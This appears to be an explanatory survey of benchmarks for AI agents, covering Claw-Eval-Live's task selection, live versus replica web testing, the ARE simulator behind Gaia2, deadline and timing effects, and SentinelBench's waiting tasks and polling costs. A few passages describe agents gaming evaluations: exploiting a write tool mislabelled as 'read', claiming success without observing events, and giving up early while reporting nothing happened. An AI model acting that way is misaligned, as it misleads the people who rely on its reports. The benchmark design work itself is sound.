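The benchmark's website, *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026), gives an idea of how far other benchmarks have drifted from demand. Repair work in files and terminals made up 27% of the demand on ClawHub but only about 8% of the tasks in existing benchmarks. Research made up 12% of the demand and about a third of the tasks. Downloads are only a rough guide to what people do with their agents, and Li and colleagues say they do not treat them as a measure of actual use. *RealClawBench* (2026) gets closer to actual use by starting from real sessions between developers and their agents, but it covers only developers. The first issue of Claw-Eval-Live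 doesn't obviously match the demand on ClawHub either. It has 18 repair tasks, or 17% of the total, although the team warns that its categories differ from one stage to another.

The selection stage has a more serious problem. Li and colleagues ranked their pilot models in advance, then used an optimisation program to choose the tasks that agreed best with that ranking. For each task, the program counted the pairs of models in which the higher-ranked one did at least as well as the lower-ranked one. It then picked the set of tasks with the highest total that included at least one task from every family. A task on which a lower-ranked model beat a higher-ranked one was therefore less likely to be included. Because the tasks were chosen to fit the pilot ranking, the leaderboard can't serve as independent evidence that the ranking was right.

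The final set also separates the models less well than its size suggests. All 13 models passed the same 19 tasks and failed the same 27, so their results differ on only the other 59. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 67.

Scores from different issues of Claw-Eval-Live are not directly comparable, as with the yearly updates once proposed for GAIA. Running some of the old models on every new issue could remedy this, and it would be cheap, since the estimated model costs for all 13 models on all 105 tasks total about $77. The larger expense is writing and checking new tasks, which the project plans to do every quarter. If the makers stop, the benchmark becomes an ordinary fixed one. Even with new issues, the environment isn't dynamic, because the data don't change while the agent works.

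### The dispute over live testing

People who favour live testing argue that replicas lack the variety of real pages, and the builders of replicas largely agree. Garg and colleagues write that synthetic sites often lack the complexity of real ones, so agents adapt too closely to them and do badly elsewhere. REAL has one shop, but an assistant has to cope with thousands. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of generated websites, adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays because its developers thought earlier replicas were too clean.

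People who favour simulation reply that nobody can check a live score later, and that write actions on real sites do harm. A test that makes real bookings, for example, costs money and takes up rooms that other people want. Ishmam and Marino also point out that a live site is a poor place to study change because it changes slowly and outside the tester's control. They built several versions of the same sites instead.

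*ClawBench* partly answers both objections. If the tester stops the final request before it reaches the site, the order never goes through. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* collection also includes full records of the runs, so others can grade them again. Regrading can only show whether the original verdict was right, though, and doesn't let anyone give a new agent the same test. Intercepting the final request also doesn't prevent earlier write actions, such as creating an account or messaging a seller.

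The case for simulation is therefore stronger for tasks with write actions, at least until site owners offer test accounts. For read-only tasks, the argument about variety is a good reason to avoid replicas but a much weaker reason to avoid snapshots, which consist of real pages.

### How well replica scores predict live ones

To be useful, a replica has to rank agents in the same order as the original would, or agents at least have to fail the same tasks on both, but the two don't have to look exactly alike. *WebForge* uses real product information and images from sites such as Amazon and Booking.com to make its sites more realistic. This makes it more plausible that scores will carry over to live sites, but only running the same agents on both kinds of site can show that they do. The RetroSearch comparison is such a test, but it covers only searching and reading, so it doesn't show whether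 success in booking on Staynb predicts success in booking on Airbnb.

Robotics researchers have the same problem and have measured it more often, with widely varying results. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared the rankings of nine robot models in simulation and in reality and found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure. Agreement was worst on tasks that need precise alignment. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 for another simulator, across eight robot control programs. A website's buttons are much easier to copy accurately than physical friction, but the spread in these results still suggests that evidence for one replica is of little use in judging another.

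Web testers could borrow SureSim, a robotics method described in the same review. It combines many simulated trials with a few paired ones, in which the robot does the same task in simulation and in reality. The pairs show how far to trust the other simulated trials. When simulation and reality agreed poorly, adding simulated trials made the estimate no more precise than one based on the real trials alone.

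A web tester could pick twenty or thirty read-only tasks, run several agents of different strengths on the replica and the real site in the same week, and compare the results task by task. If an agent passes a task on the replica but fails it on the real site, its trajectory will often show what the replica lacks. Even if the agents rank the same on both sites, the tester shouldn't present the replica's score as the success rate users will see. One video-based simulator in the review ranked conditions well, with a correlation of 0.86, but underestimated how often the robots would succeed.

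### Which environment answers which question

| Question | Environment | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| How well does this commercial assistant work on today's web? | Live sites | The score holds only for the dates of the test |
| Which of two models is better at research? | Snapshot, with the same search engine for both | Another search engine may reverse a close result |
| Does a better search tool or a better model help more? | Snapshot with a fixed search engine that the tester can swap | The supporting pages must all be in the collection |
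| Could the agent have predicted an event that has since happened? | Snapshot from before the event | Newer models may know the outcome from training |
| Does the agent book, buy and send the right things? | Replica | Missing obstacles, such as logins and CAPTCHAs |
| Does it recover when a payment or booking fails? | Replica with adjustable faults | The faults may be simpler than real ones |
| Does it notice and respond to events while it works? | Simulated world with scheduled events | A faulty schedule can fail every agent |
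| Can it do the kinds of work people ask for this year? | Reissued benchmark | Scores from different issues are not comparable |
| Will a replica's ranking hold on the real site? | Replica, plus a small set of paired live runs | Safe live runs mostly cover reading |

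## Building a simulated world that changes on its own and can be replayed

A simulated world for testing assistants needs apps for the agent to use, a plan of events that will happen without it, a clock, and a record of what happened. ARE, the open-source platform that Gaia2 runs on, is a good example of how these parts fit together.

In ARE, everything that changes the simulated world is an event, whether the agent sends an email, the user asks for something or a friend cancels dinner. All events go into one log. Meta's documentation page *Events* says this is because every method of judging a run has problems, and a full record lets testers use whichever method they prefer.

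### Apps and tools

Each app is a small program that holds its own data. The email app, for instance, holds a set of messages and has tools for searching, sending and deleting them. According to *ARE*, apps keep their data in memory instead of in an outside database, so every run can start from the same contents. Developers can also connect ARE to a live service through MCP, but they can't reset that service, just as they can't reset the live web.

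To add a tool, a developer writes a Python function and labels it. One label specifies who may use the tool: the agent, the user or the environment. In ARE's sample messaging app, the agent and the user can both send messages, but only the environment can deliver one from somebody else. Otherwise an agent waiting for a reply could write the reply itself. Another label marks the tool as "read" or "write". Gaia2's verifier checks only write actions, so if a developer labelled a write tool as "read" by mistake, an agent could use it to change things without affecting its score.

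Every ARE environment also has two standard apps. One carries messages between the agent and the user. The other, System, gives the agent the current time and lets it wait for a set period or until the next notification.

### The queue, the clock and the log

The apps and their starting contents make up a universe, which doesn't change by itself. A scenario adds the events. Each event goes through four stages:

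1. The scenario's script or a tool call creates the event, such as an email arriving from the user's mother.
2. If the event lies in the future, it goes into a queue ordered by time. The agent's own tool calls run immediately.
3. When the event is due, the environment runs it. An event happens completely or not at all.
4. The environment writes the event to the log, with its time, its result and any error.

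The clock moves in steps called ticks, each one second long by default. According to Meta's *Foundations*, at each tick the environment checks whether any conditions have come true, runs the events that are due and moves the clock forward. It does this in a separate thread, alongside the agent's program, so new messages can arrive while the agent is busy.

### The event graph

ARE links the events in a scenario in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the ones that depend on it. An event can run only after every event that points to it has happened. A list of times wouldn't be enough to describe a scenario, because many events make sense only after others, such as a reply after a question. The graph can't contain loops, since two events that depended on each other would never happen.

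The author of a scenario can time an event in three ways:

- **Absolute:** the event happens at a set time, such as 10:30:00.
- **Relative:** the event happens a set time after another one. In an example from Meta's *Events API Reference*, one event runs 30 seconds after the start and the next runs 5 seconds after that.
- **Conditional:** the environment keeps checking a condition until it comes true or a time limit runs out. For example, a driver cancels only if the agent has booked a cab.

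Whether an event is scheduled at an absolute time or relative to the agent's action affects what the scenario tests. For example, an agent might have to write to a friend, who then suggests another time to meet. If the friend's message is scheduled at an absolute time, a slow agent may receive the answer before it has asked the question. If the message is scheduled for 30 seconds after the agent's own, it always arrives in the right order, however long the agent takes to write. Relative timing is therefore better for testing how well an agent adapts, and absolute timing for testing whether it is fast enough.

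Gaia2's scenario writers drew these graphs in an editor that Meta has not released, and included the actions they expected from the agent. ARE has a mode that carries out these actions itself, so a tester can check that a scenario runs to the end before any agent tries it. The editor rejected common mistakes, such as an event with nothing leading to it. Froger and colleagues report that the editor made the work about five times faster.

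Mistakes still got through, so four people worked on each scenario. One wrote the request and the graph, two others each solved the task without seeing anyone else's solution, and a fourth compared the three. The team then ran agents on the scenarios. A scenario that no agent ever solved might be impossible, and the team found several broken ones this way. Generating scenarios from a template, such as "How many emails did I receive from {contact} in the last {duration}?", is much cheaper, but *ARE*'s developers warn that agents may do well on templates and still struggle with requests that people wrote.

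### What the agent is told

ARE can notify the agent of new events, much as a phone buzzes when a message arrives, and the tester decides which events produce a notification. According to Meta's *Notifications*, they wait in a queue until the scaffold adds them to the model's input at the beginning of its next step. A notification therefore can't interrupt a model in the middle of a reply.

ARE comes with three settings, called notification policies. The last column applies them to an email that the agent is waiting for.

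| Policy | What the agent is told about | An expected email |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The user's messages, reminders that are due, and the end of a wait that ran out of time | The agent has to look in the inbox |
| Medium (Gaia2's default) | Also new emails and chat messages, changes to orders, cancelled or finished cab rides, and calendar changes made by other people | The agent hears of it at its next step |
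| High | Also new products, discount codes, new flats to rent and updates on a cab's progress | The same, but perhaps among many other alerts |

The medium policy is a list of event types. Meta's *Environment API* describes it as covering possible consequences of the agent's actions, but ARE doesn't check what caused a particular event, so both a reply the agent asked for and an unrelated email from a shop produce a notification.

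The notification policy can change how hard a task is. In one of Gaia2's example requests, the user wants the agent to buy size 6 red running shoes as soon as a shop offers a pair for under $100. Under the medium policy, the agent gets no notification when a shop adds a product, so it has to keep checking. Under the high policy, it can wait for a notification. Under the low policy, an agent that reasonably asks to sleep until the next notification will sleep through an incoming email, because the email doesn't trigger one. Anyone who publishes a score from such an environment should therefore say which policy they used.

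### The password scenario by the clock

In the password scenario from *ARE*, the user first asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother, and then asks it to pass the password on to their father as soon as it arrives. The mother answers a chat message by email. The clock times below are invented, with her email due 30 seconds after the second request.

| Clock | What happens | Next in the queue |
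|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The user asks the agent to get the password from their mother | Nothing yet |
| 10:00:12 | The agent asks the mother in a chat message | Nothing yet |
| 10:00:20 | The agent tells the user that it has asked. The clock stops while the verifier checks the first turn | The user's second request |
| 10:00:20 | The user asks the agent to forward the password to their father when it comes | Mother's email, 10:00:50 |
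| 10:00:32 | The agent opens the chat with the mother and finds no answer | Mother's email, 10:00:50 |
| 10:00:44 | The agent searches all chats for "password" and finds only its own message | Mother's email, 10:00:50 |
| 10:00:50 | The email arrives while the model is working out its next action | Nothing |
| 10:00:54 | The agent looks in the family's group chat. Its next step then begins, with a notification about the email | Nothing |
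| 10:01:02 | The agent opens the email | Nothing |
| 10:01:10 | The agent sends the password to the father | Nothing |
| 10:01:16 | The agent tells the user that it has finished, and the clock stops for the final check | Nothing |

The queue starts empty because the later events depend on things that haven't happened yet. If the agent never reported back after asking the mother, neither the second request nor the email would arrive.

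The agent checked the group chat four seconds after the email arrived, because it had chosen that action before the email came. The mistake was harmless here, since reading a chat changes nothing. But if the agent had decided at 10:00:44 to send the mother a reminder, the reminder would have gone out after she had answered. The risk grows with thinking time, because a model that thinks for five minutes before each action can be up to five minutes behind events.

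### Charging for thinking and skipping the waits

The simplest way to make thinking take time is to let the simulated clock follow a real one. ARE's developers tried this and got lower scores from commercial models, largely because the providers limited how many requests they would accept. They left these results out because nobody could have reproduced them. By default, Gaia2 does the following instead:

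1. The scaffold sends a request to the model, and the simulated clock stops.
2. If the provider's server fails or refuses the request, the scaffold tries again while the clock stays stopped.
3. When a reply arrives, the scaffold notes how long that successful attempt took.
4. The clock jumps forward by that amount and starts running again.

If a provider's server is down for 40 seconds and then takes 10 seconds to answer, a real-time test counts 50 seconds against the agent, while Gaia2 counts 10. In the password scenario, the clock would stop at 10:00:44 and jump to 10:00:54 when the reply was ready. The mother's email and the agent's look at the group chat would then both be waiting to run. The clock should run the email first, because it was due first. Otherwise the agent could act on a world that should already have changed.

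This method excludes outages but not delays caused by a slow connection or a busy server. The scaffold measures reply time on the tester's side, so these delays still count against the agent as long as the request succeeds. Testers can avoid much of this delay by running an open model on their own machines. Excluding outages at all is also debatable. *ARE*'s developers wanted to measure the model and not the provider's servers, which is sensible when comparing models. But someone choosing an assistant for their company will have to deal with outages too, and they would learn more from a real-time test, even though nobody could repeat it exactly.

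ARE can also count every reply as taking a fixed time, one second by default, however long the model took. Froger and colleagues used this setting to remove thinking time from the Time scenarios. It makes results easier to compare across providers, but it doesn't penalize slow models.

When an agent calls one of the waiting tools, ARE stops following real time and jumps from one event to the next, so the tester doesn't have to wait as well. If the agent in the password scenario had asked at 10:00:32 to wait for the next notification, the clock would have jumped to 10:00:50. According to Meta, scenarios that span weeks or months can run in minutes this way. Agents don't always use such tools well, and Microsoft built a benchmark called SentinelBench to test how they wait.

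Skipping idle time is an old technique. fjåge's *Simulation*, from the documentation of a framework for conventional software agents, describes the usual version, in which computing takes no simulated time. That works well for programs that decide in milliseconds. But a language model may take a minute to decide, and someone can reschedule a meeting in that minute, so ARE skips idle time but advances the simulated clock by the time the model takes to decide.

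### When the agent leaves the script

Scenario writers plan the later events assuming that the agent does what it should. In the password scenario, the mother's email makes sense only if the agent has asked her for the password. But an agent might write to the wrong person, or tell the user that it has asked when it hasn't. The environment then needs a rule for whether to continue the scenario.

Gaia2 has two solutions. Both divide the scenario into turns, each of which ends when the agent reports to the user.

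The more efficient solution is to run the verifier after every turn and start the next one only if the agent has passed. If the agent wrote to the wrong person, the run ends before the user's second request. This avoids running an agent that has already failed, and it keeps the mother from answering a question she was never asked. But the tester doesn't learn how the agent would have handled the second turn.

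The simpler solution is to start the next turn whenever the agent reports to the user, regardless of what it has done. Froger and colleagues do this for the test set, where the program running the agent can't check each turn because it doesn't have the reference solution. The tester gets a longer record, but the second half may make little sense. For example, the mother might send a password that nobody asked for, and the agent could forward it without trouble.

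An agent has to pass every turn to pass the scenario, so both methods should give the same final result for the same actions. They differ in the resources they use and in what the tester can learn from a failure. A tester could check whether an agent can handle the second turn by writing a separate scenario that starts there, with the first turn already done correctly.

Even when the agent follows the script, some events need information that doesn't exist when the script is written. For example, a friend's reply to an email from the agent needs that email's ID number, which is created only when the agent sends it. The script's author therefore writes a placeholder, and the environment fills in the number once the verifier has worked out which of the agent's actions corresponds to the expected email.

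Testers who want more flexibility can use conditional events, so that a simulated mother, for example, answers only if somebody has written to her. They can also let a language model play the other people. *ARE* rebuilt τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with a model playing the user. A model can respond to almost anything the agent does, but it may respond differently each time, which makes the test harder to repeat.

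Gaia2 avoids some of these problems by controlling when changes happen. In Adaptability scenarios, the request tells the agent to report back after finishing the first part of the task, and the change comes only after that report. The friend who suggests another time for the property viewing therefore doesn't interrupt the agent during its first set of actions. This makes the scenarios easier to write and check, but real messages can arrive at any time, so the Adaptability score is weak evidence of how an agent copes with an interruption mid-task.

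### Filling the phone with a believable life

The phone's contents also have to agree from one app to the next. Meta's team had the language model Llama 3.3 70B write most of each universe, one app at a time:

1. The team took short descriptions of people from a public collection called PersonaHub, and the model expanded them into contacts who fit the universe's location. One of the contacts became the phone's owner.
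2. The model received the descriptions of two or more people and wrote chats between them, with at least ten messages each. It wrote emails in a similar way and had to think of a plausible reason for each one.
3. It filled the calendar week by week, using a summary of the previous week, for a period such as three months.
4. It wrote cab rides and flats for rent in suitable places, and then crime rates for the flats' postcodes.

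In each universe, the shopping app has 500 products from a public set of Amazon listings. The files are the same in every universe, so the retired French physics professor has the same documents as everybody else.

The order matters because each app draws on those before it. Before writing emails, the program looks up the contacts so that the model mentions only people who exist. If two apps disagree, the more basic one takes precedence, so Contacts overrides Messages. Each universe contains at least 400,000 tokens of text, not counting the files. The team required every model to accept at least 128,000 tokens, so an agent generally can't read everything on the phone and has to search it.

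Froger and colleagues list three kinds of inconsistency that they haven't fixed:

- Somebody may be chatting at a time when their calendar says they are busy.
- Two people may be close friends in one app and distant acquaintances in another.
- A message may mention a photo that isn't among the files.

The people who wrote the scenarios explored the universes and solved the tasks by hand, so they probably caught most contradictions that would make a task impossible. Smaller contradictions could still affect scores. For example, an agent that checks a message against the calendar may find an unintended conflict and ask the user about it, while an agent that doesn't check carries on and passes. Testers who build their own universes can use a program to find some of these problems by looking up every file that a message mentions and comparing the times of messages with the calendar. Friendships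 that differ between apps are harder to check because someone has to read the conversations.

### What a seed fixes

A seed is a number that determines every random choice a program makes, so the program makes the same choices each time it runs with the same seed. Froger and colleagues write that an ARE environment is deterministic if it has the same starting state and seed. This doesn't make a whole test deterministic, because the agent isn't part of the environment.

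An agent can behave differently from one run to the next for two reasons. First, a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, was 0.5 for most models in the Gaia2 tests and 1 for GPT-5. Second, the same reply can take longer on one day than on another. Because the time a model spends thinking counts toward simulated time, a slower reply can change the order of events and actions.

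The table shows this with two runs of the password scenario. In both runs, the mother's email arrives at 10:00:50 and the agent's first action after the request is the same, but the model takes 12 seconds to choose that action in one run and 35 seconds in the other.

| | 10:00:20 | 10:00:32 | 10:00:44 | 10:00:50 | 10:00:55 | 10:01:05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faster run** | Second request | Reads the chat, finds nothing | Sends the mother a reminder | **Email arrives** | Still thinking | Opens the email |
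| **Slower run** | Second request | Still thinking | Still thinking | **Email arrives** | Reads the chat, finds nothing | Opens the email |

In the faster run, the agent reads the chat, doesn't know about the email and sends a reminder. The reference solution doesn't include a reminder, so the verifier fails the run. In the slower run, the agent learns of the email right after reading the chat, opens it and can go on to pass. The faster agent fails even though both runs had the same world and seed and neither agent acted unreasonably. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't prevent this, because the difference comes from the speed of one reply.

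The agent's behaviour can also affect the simulator's random choices. If the simulator draws one random number per tool call to decide whether the call fails, an extra call changes which number each later call gets. Developers can avoid this by fixing in advance which calls will fail, for example the second attempt to send an email.

Most of Gaia2 is probably less sensitive to reply times than this example. In Adaptability scenarios, the events always follow the agent's report, so a slow reply can't change their order. Time and Noise scenarios are more sensitive, because Time scenarios can include events that don't depend on the agent, and Noise adds ten random events a minute. Froger and colleagues ran every scenario three times to allow for variation, but they didn't measure how much of it came from the order of events. A tester could estimate this by running the same scenarios several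 times with measured thinking time and several times with a fixed time per reply. If the results vary much less with the fixed time, the order of events is an important cause of the variation.

Some real-time game tests advance the simulated clock according to how many tokens the agent generates, so a slow server has no effect. But the agent still generates a different number of tokens on each run, so the order of events can change.

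Testers can repeat a run exactly by replaying its log. The recorded actions take the place of the model, and everything happens at its original time. Hugging Face notes that the record includes response times and that testers can export it as a JSON file, which other programs can read. A replay shows whether the verifier judged the run correctly, but not how the agent would do on another attempt.

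ARE also lets developers go back to an earlier point in a run, edit what the agent thought or did, and continue from there. A tester could use this to investigate a failure that seems to be bad luck. In the faster run above, they could go back to 10:00:44, replace the reminder with a short wait, and see whether the agent then finds the email and forwards the password.

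## Testing deadlines, waiting and monitoring

People ask assistants to send a reminder at four o'clock or to buy tickets when sales open. An agent can understand such a request and still fail because it acts too late. It can also succeed but spend several dollars refreshing a page while it waits. A test of this kind of work therefore has to record what the agent did, when it acted, and how much the waiting cost.

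### Deadlines in Gaia2

An agent should be able to finish each scenario in Gaia2's Time split within five minutes, a limit Froger and colleagues set to make the scenarios easier to write and run. The scenarios differ in what triggers the agent's action and how often the agent has to act.

| | Once | Repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| **At a set time** | Send Jo a follow-up message in two minutes if she hasn't replied | Delete new emails once a minute for four minutes |
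| **After an event** | Buy an item as soon as it is available | For two minutes, delete any email about "Black Friday" as it arrives |

The scenarios also contain distractors, which are events that look like the one the agent is waiting for.

The verifier accepts an action from 5 seconds before the due moment until 25 seconds after it. It measures the due moment from the event that sets the deadline, such as an email's arrival or a message the agent itself sent. It doesn't check timing when the reference solution's delay is one second or less, so the scenario writers give anything that should happen "immediately" a delay of two seconds. The agent therefore has up to 27 seconds to complete these actions.

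In one scenario, the user wants the agent to ask the colleagues they are meeting that day who is ordering the cab. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent should order one itself. The agent has to place the order between 175 and 205 seconds after sending the messages. Suppose an agent waits the full 180 seconds and then needs three steps. The table compares an agent that takes 5 seconds per step with one that takes 40 (both speeds are invented).

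| Seconds after the messages | 5 seconds per step | 40 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stops waiting | 180 | 180 |
| Reads the chats | 185 | 220 |
| Compares the cabs on offer | 190 | 260 |
| Orders a cab | 195 | 300 |
| **Result** | In time | 95 seconds too late |

Three steps fit into the 25 seconds only if each takes about 8 seconds or less, which is fast for a model that reasons at length. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 19 seconds per response for GPT-6.1-sol at its medium reasoning setting. At that speed, the order would come at 237 seconds.

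The slow agent could try to start early, but to order at 205 seconds, it would have to begin its first step at 85 seconds and read the chats at 125, almost a minute before the colleagues' time to reply ran out. ARE would notify it of later messages at the start of each step. The step that produces the order would begin at 165 seconds, so the agent couldn't take account of a reply that came at 170. It could meet the deadline only by deciding to order before it knew whether anyone would answer in time.

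### Removing the thinking time

An agent can score low on the Time split because it is slow or because it can't do the tasks. Running the split without counting thinking time, as Froger and colleagues did, helps to separate these causes. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 26.7%, and GPT-5 (high)'s rose from 0.0% to 34.4%.

GPT-5 (high) completed about a third of the tasks when thinking took almost no time, but none when delay counted. A faster server wouldn't have helped it with the other two thirds. Claude 4 Sonnet could do fewer tasks, but it still completed about three in ten of those when delay counted. Which model is better at time-sensitive work therefore depends on whether delay counts.

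GPT-5's scores at three reasoning settings suggest that thinking causes a good part of the lost points. Between the minimal and the high setting, its score on Execution rose from 31.9% to 69.2%, while its score on Time fell from 5.2% to 0.0%. Thinking doesn't explain the whole loss, because the measured reply times also include delays from the network and the provider's servers.

The scaffold could also be lowering the Time scores, since an agent that can make only one tool call per step needs five steps to message five colleagues. But when Froger and colleagues allowed several calls at once, the scores barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 8.1% to 9.5%, and GPT-5 (low) went from 2.3% to 1.0%, although its runs became 207 seconds shorter on average. The team concluded that the models are the main limit, not the scaffold. That may be right, but the test shows only that this one change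 to the scaffold doesn't help. With parallel calls, Claude 4 Sonnet still scored 17 points lower than it did when thinking time wasn't counted, and that gap comes from delay, not from poor planning. The test also left out GPT-5 (high), which had the most to gain.

These are scores from 2025, and the newer, faster models that Feng and colleagues tested no longer score near zero.

### Whether speed belongs in a capability score

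A good reason to count speed is that a user whose cab comes late can miss a train whether the assistant was slow or confused. The main objection is that speed depends on the servers as well as the model. A provider can make the same model faster by adding hardware, which makes the published score wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

Pan and colleagues addressed this by running the same tasks with different timing. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. While a model works out its next move, the game keeps applying the previous one, so Mario may run into an enemy before the jump command arrives. The table compares GPT-6.1-sol with Jev, a model that only chooses from a list of actions and takes about half a second to do so. Scores measure progress from 0 to 100, averaged over the six games.

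| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused while the model responds | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Normal speed | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times normal speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice normal speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when the games paused, and much worse overall when they didn't. These games need a reaction within a second or so, so the reversal is weak evidence about office work, where a delay of 19 seconds often doesn't matter. But it shows that scores from a paused test can lead people to choose the wrong model.

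A live score reflects the quality of quick decisions as well as their speed. Another small model, Open-Jev-2B, responded slightly faster than Jev but scored 1.7. Jev's score rose from 13.5 to 24.2 after GPT-6.1-sol studied its failures between games and wrote instructions for it, though GPT-6.1-sol gave no help during play.

Developers can also train a model to judge how long to think, so timing looks more like a skill than a property of the hardware. Schneider and colleagues trained a small model on games that kept running while it reasoned, and gradually shortened the time it had. On the kinds of task it had trained on, it lost only 18% of its reward under time pressure, while a version trained on paused games lost nearly all of its reward under the same pressure. Part of the improvement came from showing the model new states of the game while it was still reasoning. ARE, by contrast, delivers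 notifications only at the next step.

Measuring time in tokens instead of seconds prevents server speed from affecting an agent's score. Wen and colleagues checked this method against real time, using DeepSeek's models in three games. Running time rose almost exactly in line with the number of tokens, and the same agent design, AgileThinker, scored highest in all three games under either measure. AgileThinker runs one model that plans at length alongside another that reads the unfinished plan and acts before time runs out. When the time per move fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, AgileThinker's average score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the score of an agent that only planned fell from 0.92 to 0.05.

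However, Wen and colleagues warn against using a token clock to compare different models, because models split text into tokens differently. A model that produces its tokens faster also gains no advantage under a token clock. The method is good for comparing two scaffolds around the same model but poor for choosing an assistant.

It is probably most useful to publish two scores, one with thinking time and one without, along with the reply times. The average reply time can hide occasional long delays. In Mario, for example, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed usually answered in under a second, but one reply in twenty took more than 13 seconds. Such a delay in the last step of the cab scenario would take more than half of the 25 seconds.

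Few benchmarks allow this comparison yet. According to the overview by Pan and colleagues, VideoGameBench has both live and paused versions, and OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop work, uses real time for some of its 108 tasks. Most other real-time tests are also games, so apart from Gaia2 there is little evidence on deadlines in ordinary assistant work.

### Watching a page until something happens

Gaia2's deadlines are at most five minutes away, and by default the agent gets a notification when a message arrives. Many real requests involve watching a web page for much longer, with no notification. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks on ten replicas of popular web services, such as MicroMail (email), MicroHood (share trading) and MicroHub (code hosting). Each task follows a script in which events happen over time, such as emails arriving, people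 posting job adverts, and share prices moving between preset values. By default the script lasts ten minutes, and the event the agent is waiting for comes at a random moment within it.

| Type of task | Number | Example | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 38 | Tell the user when a share reaches $520 | It reports at any time after the event |
| Active | 42 | Apply for a new job that mentions Kubernetes | It reports or the run ends with the site's database in the right state |
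| No-operation | 20 | Tell the user when Lena Whitford emails (she never does) | It hasn't reported by the end |

Some tasks have a fixed target, such as ten unread messages, and others have a relative one, such as three more emails in the junk folder than there are now. For a relative target, the agent has to remember the starting number, which may be difficult after half an hour of checking.

A run has four stages:

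1. **Before the start.** The test program loads the site's data, the script and a database query that checks for success.
2. **Ready.** The program gives the agent its task. The clock starts only when the agent's browser opens the first page, so a slow browser launch doesn't count against it.
3. **Running.** Events happen on schedule. The agent reports by going to a contact form, which ends the run. If it never reports, the run ends 30 seconds after the script does.
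4. **Completed.** The program runs the query, records the times and resets the site.

Reaction time is the time from the event until the agent reports. The benchmark also records how many tokens each task used and what they cost, but it relies on the agent's own count.

The no-operation tasks, in which nothing happens, are meant to catch agents that claim success without having seen anything. An agent that always reported after nine and a half minutes would pass about 36 of the 38 passive tasks without looking at the page, and one that never reported would pass all 20 no-operation tasks. An agent can therefore get a respectable total score while doing very little. With one set of tools, GPT-4o completed 46 tasks, of which 20 were no-operation tasks. Readers of a SentinelBench score should look at the three task types separately.

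### Sleeping or waiting for a condition

Maldaner and colleagues gave the same agent one of two tools for waiting. The sleep tool pauses the agent for a number of seconds, after which the agent has to look at the page again itself. The other tool, wait_for, takes a condition in plain language and a time limit, and does the watching for the agent:

1. It saves the text of the page.
2. Once a second, it compares the current text with the saved version.
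3. If something new has appeared, it sends only the changes to a language model and asks whether they meet the condition. It waits at least ten seconds between questions, and up to a minute on a busy page.
4. It reloads the page after three minutes and then less often, in case the page doesn't update by itself.
5. It returns control to the agent when the condition is met or the time runs out.

The team then slowed the scripts to a quarter of their normal speed, so that a task could take 40 minutes. These are the results for GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting:

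| | Sleep, 10 minutes | wait_for, 10 minutes | Sleep, 40 minutes | wait_for, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 100 | 68 | 75 | 56 | 69 |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42.3 s | 51.7 s | 38.9 s | 54.8 s |

Runs with the sleep tool cost much more than runs with wait_for, and the difference grows with the length of the wait. In the ten-minute runs, agents with the sleep tool often slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all. The most expensive task in the 40-minute runs cost $31.15 with sleep and $10.59 with wait_for.

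The evidence on completed tasks is weaker. With 100 tasks, a difference of seven could easily be chance, and even 13 isn't conclusive. But the trajectories suggest a real cause. With the sleep tool, GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped watching and reported that nothing had happened yet, and most of its failures in the 40-minute runs came from giving up too early. In the ten-minute runs, wait_for helped with passive and no-operation tasks, but the sleep tool led to about four more completed active tasks.

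GPT-5.4 reacted faster with the sleep tool in both sets of runs, perhaps because wait_for limits how often it reloads the page and calls the model. However, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model both reacted about twice as fast with wait_for. The medians also cover only successful tasks, so the two tools' figures come from partly different sets of tasks. With either tool, GPT-5.4's typical reaction would be too slow for the 27 seconds Gaia2 allows, although SentinelBench agents also have to read screenshots and navigate a website.

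Agents rarely fail in SentinelBench because they react slowly, since most conditions stay true once met. An email that arrives at minute 12 is still in the inbox at minute 20. Maldaner and colleagues suggest adding conditions that hold only briefly, such as a share price that dips below $500 and recovers. An agent that checks too rarely would then miss the condition, which would lower its success rate.

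SentinelBench also takes a long time to run. ARE can skip idle time, but SentinelBench can't, because it uses a real web browser, which depends on the clock for security certificates, animations and labels such as "posted 5 minutes ago". Running the tasks in the 40-minute version one after another could take up to 67 hours.

### What polling costs

Checking a page again and again is called polling. It is expensive for an agent because a language model normally rereads the whole record of the run before each action. If each check adds *k* tokens to the record, the model reads *k* tokens at the first check, 2*k* at the second and *nk* at the *n*th. The total is

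*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 ≈ *kn*²/2.

Doubling the number of checks therefore roughly quadruples the number of tokens. Suppose an agent watches a page for 40 minutes and each check adds 1,000 tokens. The table compares checking every 10 seconds with checking every minute, at $2 per million input tokens, the price Pan and colleagues give for GPT-6.1-sol.

| | 240 checks | 40 checks |
|---|---|---|
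| Time between checks | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
| Average delay before the agent sees an event | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Tokens read | 28.9 million | 0.8 million |
| Cost of reading them | $57.84 | $1.64 |
| Cost if repeated text is 90% cheaper | $6.22 | $0.24 |

When the agent checks six times as often, it notices the event 25 seconds sooner on average but reads about 35 times as many tokens. It may also run out of context, since a model that accepts 128,000 tokens would reach that limit after about 21 minutes.

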